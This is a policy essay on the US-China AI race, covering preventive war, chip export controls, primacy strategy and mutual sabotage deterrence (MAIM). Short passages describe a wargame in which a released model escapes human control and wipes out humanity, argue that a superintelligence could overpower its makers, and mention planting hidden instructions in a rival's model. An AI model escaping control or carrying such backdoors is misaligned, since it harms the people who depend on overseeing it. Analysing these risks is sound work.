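Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed an Iraqi bomb could destroy his small country, so he expected a far worse shift in power than Johnson's advisers had. The attack was also much less risky, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret uranium enrichment programme, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam try harder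 to get one.

The two decisions fit the RAND framework well. Israel expected a disastrous shift in power and little harm to itself from attacking, while the United States expected a modest shift and greater harm. A race to superintelligence could combine the fear that moved Begin with the prospect of far worse harm than deterred Johnson's advisers. Neither China in 1964 nor Iraq in 1981 could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak evidence about what the United States or China would do to the other. Osirak does suggest that a state that lost its largest data centres might spread its remaining chips among smaller, hidden sites, making its project harder to watch or to bomb again.

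### Miscalculation

War can also start because two governments disagree about who would win. Suppose each thinks it has a 70% chance of victory and expects war to do it damage equal to 10% of the value of whatever they are disputing. Each will then insist on at least 60% of the prize. Those demands add up to 120%, so no division can satisfy both. If the expected damage were 50%, each would settle for 20% and a bargain would be easy to find. Nuclear weapons therefore make overconfidence less dangerous, as long as both governments believe a war would become nuclear.

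AI makes such disagreements more likely because its capabilities are hard to count and demonstrate. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if it reveals a way into its rival's computers, the rival can close it. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had broken into its systems. During a crisis, leaders might have to act quickly on huge quantities of AI-generated information, some of it planted by third parties who wanted a war.

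Experts disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps argues in her volume with colleagues that the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states must guess what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might give them a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes developers careless. Kreps's argument applies better to wars that start from misjudgement than to preventive wars. Openness would help two governments agree on who was ahead, but if it showed that one was about to dominate, it would confirm the other's reason to attack.

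### AI in nuclear command

Few people propose letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union automated part of the process in the 1980s. It built Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the system left the final decision to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, because they have the most reason to fear that a surprise attack would leave nobody able to respond. A 2022 North Korean law orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would decide.

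AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses the worry that political leaders will delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, arguing that they trust their own judgement too much to do so. It argues that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could easily agree to keep AI out of these decisions because neither would have considered anything else. This is persuasive about the final order, but less reassuring about the advice leaders receive before giving it.

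In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An officer with a modern AI system might find it harder to disagree, especially if the system had usually been right and could give fluent reasons. Rendall and colleagues warn that such systems could miss things people grasp intuitively, inherit biases from their training data, or be manipulated by an adversary. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that modeled everyone as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. But a good system could also catch errors that tired and frightened people would miss. Having a person make the final decision is useful, but it offers little protection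 if that person has only a few minutes and no independent way to check the system's output.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, with or without an AI race. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island began making chips. But Taiwan now makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race gives both governments another reason to care who controls the island.

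China probably couldn't capture Taiwan's chip industry intact. The factories need foreign machines, spare parts, software and skilled staff, and the fighting might destroy the factories themselves. But a Chinese government that expected to lose the race could still gain by denying Taiwan's chips to the United States. American export controls slow China down, but they also weaken one of its reasons to leave the factories alone. They already keep many of the best Taiwanese-made chips out of China, so China would lose less than the United States, at least in AI, if production stopped.

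Invading Taiwan would be a slow way for China to win an AI race, because American companies could go on training models for years with the chips they had already installed. China would also risk a war with the United States and lose much of its foreign trade. Concern about AI seems less likely to cause an invasion by itself than to tip the decision of Chinese leaders who were already considering one for other reasons.

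A war that began over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once China and the United States were already fighting. President Johnson's advisers reasoned similarly in 1964, when they rejected an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites but agreed to consider attacking them if war broke out for another reason. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres and disrupted American military systems.

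### What crisis exercises show

Researchers simulate superintelligence crises because nobody has been through one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams representing governments and companies allocate limited resources as AI advances. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. No team put any resources into safety research that turn. The players avoided an all-out war, but in the game's 2027 one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

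The game's facilitators oversaw 43 sessions in about four years and repeatedly found that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended on cooperation. These outcomes partly reflect the rules, because the organisers built the game on their belief that very powerful AI is coming soon and will probably be dangerous. The link between a chip ban and an invasion was also the moderator's judgement. The game's creators admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction, and its moderator in Paris said he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong.

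In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American officials who must advise on a sudden crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Only some of the scenarios concern rivalry between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a response. Jake Sullivan told TIME that the Biden White House began its own exercises in 2022, playing out American and Chinese moves, but the details are classified.

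None of these games can show how likely a war is. Each run starts with a crisis that the designers wrote, so it provides no evidence of how often such crises would arise. Players know that nobody will die, so they may act more boldly than real leaders would, or try to make the game interesting. The number of runs is also small. Even if a scenario had a 50% chance of ending in war, four runs would all end peacefully one time in sixteen.

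Comparing players who face the same crisis is more informative. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that whether leaders attack depends heavily on their beliefs about AGI. But players who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

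## Staying ahead: primacy and the denial of chips

People who think the first state to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage often conclude that the United States should make sure it gets there first, a strategy known as primacy. Its advocates accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but they argue that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful in a way that a close race does not.

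### The plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the fullest version of this strategy in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He expected the US government to take charge of building AGI by about 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories working for it much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. The project would guard its models against spies and reach superintelligence before China. If alignment proved difficult, it would spend part of its lead on safety. He thought a lead of two years instead of two months could decide whether that work succeeded. From a position of strength, Washington would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

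In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits. Amodei hoped that a growing number of countries would join, until even the coalition's worst enemies were better off giving up the contest.

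The Trump administration follows part of this plan. It denies China the best American chips and wants the rest of the world to use American AI. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent treated the lead itself as the protection, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want to use it to gain time and bargaining power.

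Besides assuming that AI could bring dominance at all, the strategy needs four premises:

1. The United States has a large lead.
2. It can keep that lead.
3. It will spend part of the lead on safety.
4. Its rivals will accept the result.

Advocates also argue that slowing everyone down would delay safety work too. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, alignment researchers may need highly capable systems to study, and may even need them to do some of the research. On this view, it would be better to reach those systems first and pause there.

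How long the pause could last depends on how fast both sides move. If *L* is the lead in months of progress, *r* the rival's speed and *f* the leader's speed (both as fractions of full speed), the lead runs out after

*L* / (*r* − *f*) months

With a lead of three months, roughly the upper estimate of China's present lag, this gives:

| Rival's speed | Leader stops completely | Leader continues at half speed |
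| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 3 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 months | 12 months |
| Half | 6 months | The lead never runs out |

A two-year lead would make each of these periods eight times as long. Slowing the rival also helps a great deal, which is why advocates of primacy care so much about chips.

### Where the supply of chips can be cut

China finds foreign suppliers especially hard to replace at three stages of chip-making. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the best AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of them on silicon discs called wafers. Fabrication depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer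 and produces more faulty chips.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a company outside the United States may need an American licence to sell goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department began the present controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chip-making equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that exchanged data with one another more slowly but were otherwise nearly as powerful. The bureau restricted those too in October 2023. In December 2024, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), it widened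 the foreign direct product rule and blacklisted more companies. It also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

President Trump partly reversed course in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but in January 2026 they began to judge each application on its merits under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

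Many of these chips never reached their buyers. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports because it wanted the companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and that it gave no reason.

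Chinese companies had meanwhile found they could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarise guidance of 31 May 2026, which clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. The guidance did not settle whether a data centre owned by another company could rent computing power to a Chinese-headquartered one.

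On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* likewise puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

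That is a low limit for training a leading model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 older Nvidia chips, which together score about 32 million. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work among them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also makes it harder for factories to produce restricted designs by mistake. Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* that existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences, and that commercial recommendation systems, such as those used in online shops, are exempt.

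The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity as a service, and it supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

### What the controls have achieved

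The controls have helped leave China short of computing power. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, puts the country at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies needed. It installed many of them in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this centre had about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

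Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in November DeepSeek limited use of its chatbot so that it would have more chips for training. American companies ration their services too, so these shortages are weak evidence about the effect of the controls. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba gave more direct evidence when they said a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

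Renting and smuggling have made the controls much less effective than they look on paper. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and get another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Some Chinese clusters already contain smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that investigators recently found some in a data centre used by China Telecom.

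If the United States closed both routes completely, China would lose about 40% of its forecast computing power. If a laboratory has to quadruple its computing power each year to keep pace with the frontier, losing 40% would set it back about four and a half months. That would more than double China's present lag but still leave the United States far short of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because Chinese companies were already looking for ways to use American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

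Chip controls also do little to stop distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. This takes much less computing power than matching the better model independently. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation could help explain why Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones despite the large difference in chips. Clever algorithms probably help too. Without the controls there might be no gap at all, so the small gap doesn't prove that they have failed.

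Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* relays a CNBC report that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the newspaper that the gap could last "for quite some time", a surprising admission in Chinese state media.

### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls push China to build an industry outside American influence. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, increased its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but most of the chips counted are not advanced AI processors. DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, will be a better test. People familiar with the work say the company has been training it on Huawei chips. If V5 is competitive, Chinese chips will have proved good enough to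 train frontier models, though Huawei would still have to make enough of them.

Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, replies that China's leaders have already decided not to depend on foreign chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports him. The number of chips it left waiting in Hong Kong equaled 80% of Huawei's planned output for the year. A government willing to go without that many chips is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry because Washington offers to sell more.

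American policy may be the weaker part of the plan, because keeping a lead for years would take more consistency than the United States has shown. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip rules in January 2025, and the Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce them. It then approved H200 sales, and tightened the controls again in November 2026 after a scandal at Nvidia involving alleged Chinese espionage. Huang resigned as chief executive, but Nvidia brought him back after Trump lobbied for his return.

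### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

When a government slows down, its rival visibly gets closer. In return, the government lowers the chance of a disaster that might not have happened anyway. Officials also can't be sure how large their lead is, so they will always have a reason to keep some of it in reserve.

The H200 decision is a small test of how Washington uses its advantage. In January 2026 it gave up part of its lead in chips and sought tariff revenue and business for American companies in return. It could have asked China to limit dangerous models or allow compliance checks, but the published conditions covered supply, security and trade. When Trump insisted that September that the United States would stay ahead, he also treated the lead as something to keep rather than bargain with.

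The record of companies also gives reason for doubt. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". That approach would widen the lead without using any of it to slow down. Other company leaders want to slow down, but a chief executive who does so alone may lose ground to American competitors long before China catches up.

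Aschenbrenner could reply that 2026 was too early for a fair test. He wanted to use the lead during the intelligence explosion, when alignment would be most urgent and officials could see the danger. He may be right, but by then officials would also see more clearly what they stood to gain. If a government had not decided beforehand what would make it stop, it would have to decide during the race.

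### Would rivals accept the result?

China reacted mildly to the November rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chip-makers need, so reinstating the ban would have been an effective way to retaliate. It chose not to, probably because it valued the trade truce between the two countries.

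Under Amodei's plan, China would eventually give up competing in exchange for a promised share of the benefits. Accepting permanent subordination in this way is very different from tolerating a limit on chips. It also raises the commitment problem again, because China couldn't be sure the promise would be kept. More chip controls wouldn't solve that problem.

### The Manhattan trap

Advocates of primacy favor racing to superintelligence because they think it would let its owner overpower any other state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, racing is dangerous even for the winner, for three reasons.

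- **War:** China would have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished.
- **Loss of control:** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers' attempts to restrain it.
- **Tyranny:** Whoever commanded such a system could use it against courts, legislatures and voters at home as well as against foreign enemies.

An advocate of racing could answer that superintelligence would be less powerful than this, but then losing the race would be less terrible and there would be less need to run it.

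The argument is persuasive that the stakes are high, but it doesn't establish how likely each disaster is. A system powerful enough to escape might not try to if its makers had solved alignment. China might not notice the danger in time or might judge an attack hopeless. Someone could accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning and still want to race if they thought these outcomes unlikely and a Chinese victory both likely and disastrous.

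### Power at home

Barnett and Scher list an authoritarian power grab among the ways a US national project could fail. A single project would limit misuse and let the government impose one set of safeguards. But rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI systems that did the same work might obey anyone with the right password.

Aschenbrenner thinks the alternative is worse. If private companies build superintelligence, their unelected chief executives will hold this power. A government project would at least work under the constitution, overseen by Congress and the courts. This is a good argument against trusting one company, but oversight would be difficult in a project that had to keep its secrets from China, because rules that kept out spies could also keep out most of Congress. If the project did end in an American dictatorship, it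 would have destroyed much of the reason for wanting the United States to win.

### If the careful stop

Advocates of primacy answer many of these objections by arguing that the race would be more dangerous if the United States dropped out than if it led. If the more careful competitor holds back, they say, the less careful one reaches the frontier first and makes the decisions about safety. Anthropic has long justified building powerful models on similar grounds.

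This answer is convincing only if the rival is close behind, would carry on alone and would take greater risks. Chinese laboratories' models are close in quality, but the laboratories depend heavily on American chips, and there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. It is also unclear who is more careful. Each competitor can believe that it is the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they reply that no such certainty exists and that one state's choice affects the other's.

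The United States could deny chips to China without racing. It could keep the controls and also slow its own companies, so that both countries advanced at half speed and the American lead stayed the same. But China would be unable to distinguish this policy from primacy unless it could see that the American laboratories had slowed down.

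## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A state that can't tell whether its rival has slowed down could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would threaten each other this way as superintelligence came closer, and argued that governments should turn these threats into a stable system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power could destroy any other that attacked it.

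### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment is a threat to do so much harm that an action would not be worth taking even if it succeeded. Threatening an invader with economic sanctions works this way, and so does mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a country under nuclear attack can't save its own cities but can destroy the attacker's. Deterrence by denial means convincing a rival that its action will fail, for example by arming an ally that the rival might invade.

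MAIM relies mainly on denial, because a state that expects saboteurs to ruin its superintelligence project has less reason to start one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that analysts often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial may not deter anyone unless the project is almost certain to fail.

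### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether it would end in domination or in loss of control. The state could raise the pressure in steps, giving the rival a chance to back down after each:

1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. Attack its computers openly.
4. Strike its data centres or power supply with conventional weapons.
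5. Threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

By the last step, denial has turned into punishment.

Proponents of deterrence by the threat of sabotage most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. This process could produce an intelligence explosion.

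Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, non-proliferation, means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan. States would keep competing over ordinary AI but stop trying to control superintelligence alone.

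Deterrence and non-proliferation partly conflict. Barnett and Scher observe that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM might choose not to aim for the highest level of computer security, and might put data centres in remote places so that attacks on them would kill fewer people. Most governments would struggle to defend either policy to voters.

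### The comparison with nuclear weapons

For MAIM to work, states need to detect a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, agree on what is forbidden, believe one another's threats and gain something from restraint. MAD meets most of these conditions more easily.

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the forbidden act | Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | Spies have to judge how capable an unfinished AI system will be |
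| Being able to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities | Sabotage may damage only part of a project, which can then restart |
| A clear line | A nuclear attack | Some degree of automation in AI research |
| A believable threat | The state that retaliates is already under nuclear attack | The saboteur strikes first and may bring retaliation on itself |
| A reason for restraint | A state that does not attack keeps its cities | A state gives up a powerful technology and has to trust that its rival will too |

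Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a similar comparison and add that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standard of MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could identify the culprit.

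This answers the objection about surviving a first strike, but only part of the objection about identifying the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't work if the rival mistakes an attack for a software bug or blames the wrong country. MAIM also requires better judgement than MAD, because a government has to act in advance, and predicting what a research programme will lead to is harder than recognising an attack.

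### Seeing the danger in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. MIRI notes that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a finished model can improve further when they give it new tools. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions with less information.

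A state could miss a rival's bid for dominance or see one where there is none. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Suppose spies watch 20 large AI projects, only one of which is a bid for dominance. If they recognise the real one 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each of the others 10% of the time, about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

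Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. A race would indeed cause the fear and the bad intelligence either way. But a government that has publicly promised to attack once a rival reaches a certain point may feel it has to do so even on doubtful evidence, because otherwise its later threats would be less credible.

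Analysts also disagree about how much warning rivals would have. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could proceed too quickly for rivals to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would let a state respond gradually, but if the process took only two weeks, espionage alone might take longer than that.

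### What Stuxnet did

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known attempt to sabotage a strategic programme by hacking. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to attack the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium, though neither has officially admitted this. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on USB sticks or contractors' computers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, and hid the changes from the operators.

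The Stuxnet worm appears to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which MIRI estimates was perhaps 11% of the machines it could have damaged. Iran soon replaced them, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, roughly twice as many as before the attack. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years.

An AI project might recover even faster. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model, so they can return to the last good one. Their chips may be of several types and belong to several companies, which makes it hard for one worm to reach them all. Operators can also cut the power once they notice something wrong. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but neither ever stopped the other, though he acknowledges that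 the sample is small.

In other ways AI is more vulnerable than uranium enrichment. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but few countries can replace thousands of advanced chips. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests that sabotage might not even require breaking anything, since China could make American commanders afraid to use an American model by planting hidden instructions in it, or simply by claiming to have done so.

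The evidence suggests that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it permanently. If a rival could destroy three months of work every year, a two-year project would take two years and eight months. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept such a delay, since they want MAIM to hold off superintelligence only until states have built something more reliable.

However, the less violent methods could stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a leading project could set large numbers of AI systems to finding and repairing its own security flaws. They add that hackers have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. If hacking and covert sabotage failed, a state that wanted to stop its rival could do so only with missiles.

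### A project that advances through software alone

A laboratory that already has a large data centre could improve its algorithms and gradually hand more research to AI systems without building anything new. The systems might do 30% of the work without human help one month, 33% the next and eventually nearly all of it. From outside, the building and its power consumption could look much the same. Because each step would be small, no month would bring an obvious reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem.

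Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has kept open the possibility of a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down its power grid. A state could start with a vague warning and make it clearer through talks. Delaney similarly notes that Russia flies more carefully near NATO countries than it would if it knew its aircraft wouldn't be shot down, although nobody has published an exact rule for when they would be.

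Ambiguity is less useful when a state can't observe the activity it wants to limit. A blackout is obvious, but a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders noticing. States might do better to forbid something visible. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. Abecassis would set limits even earlier, on advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power. That would give more warning but also delay many useful applications of AI.

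Better algorithms could eventually undermine limits on computing power too. If the number of chips needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, fewer than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI but probably couldn't halt it permanently.

Theft might work better than destruction against a project of this kind. MAIM's defender counts stealing model weights as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Stealing an algorithm could likewise end its inventor's monopoly on it without a physical attack. But theft would not prevent loss of control over the AI, and might make it more likely by giving a second country the means to build the same system.

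### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying his estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

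The doubt about China's response comes largely from the danger of escalation. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even hacking a data centre could be risky. A missile strike would be much riskier because, as Delaney notes, China's long-range missiles apparently can't hit the United States in a way that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, and American officers might have only minutes to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

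Washington might also think China was bluffing. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Starting with small attacks could show that China was serious, but the United States could still respond with its own threat. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of promising massive retaliation, hardening data centres and hiding progress. The defender of MAIM who replied to them considers retaliatory threats a plausible but destabilising way to circumvent MAIM.

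Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 but became accepted policy within a few decades. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence. The description could fit both. A government trying to preserve the balance of power would still be threatening to attack another country over something currently legal and normal.

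Both sides would also have to change their attitudes at about the same time. If Chinese leaders believed that automated research justified an attack and American leaders had never considered the idea, a Chinese strike would look like unprovoked aggression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore say that governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work.

### Making restraint worthwhile

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage is much of a deterrent. A state that stops its own project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue.

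A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would need to be. Let *G* be what a state gains if it builds superintelligence alone, *C* what it loses if sabotage stops it, and *R* what it gets by holding back. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, holding back is better when

*p* > (*G* − *R*) / (*G* + *C*)

The values below are only illustrative, with *G* set at 10.

| What the state expects | *C* | *R* | Sabotage must succeed |
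| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It loses only the project | 1 | 0 | More than 91% of the time |
| It also suffers attacks on other assets | 10 | 0 | More than 50% |
| It loses only the project, but restraint brings rewards | 1 | 4 | More than 55% |
| Both wider attacks and rewards | 10 | 4 | More than 30% |

Judging by Stuxnet's record, a 91% chance of successful sabotage seems unachievable. Wider attacks would lower the chance of success needed for deterrence but make war more likely, while rewards would lower it without that danger. MIRI therefore suggests studying offers to share the benefits of AI alongside threats. Cautious leaders might hold back at lower probabilities than these because they would dislike gambling on such a large project.

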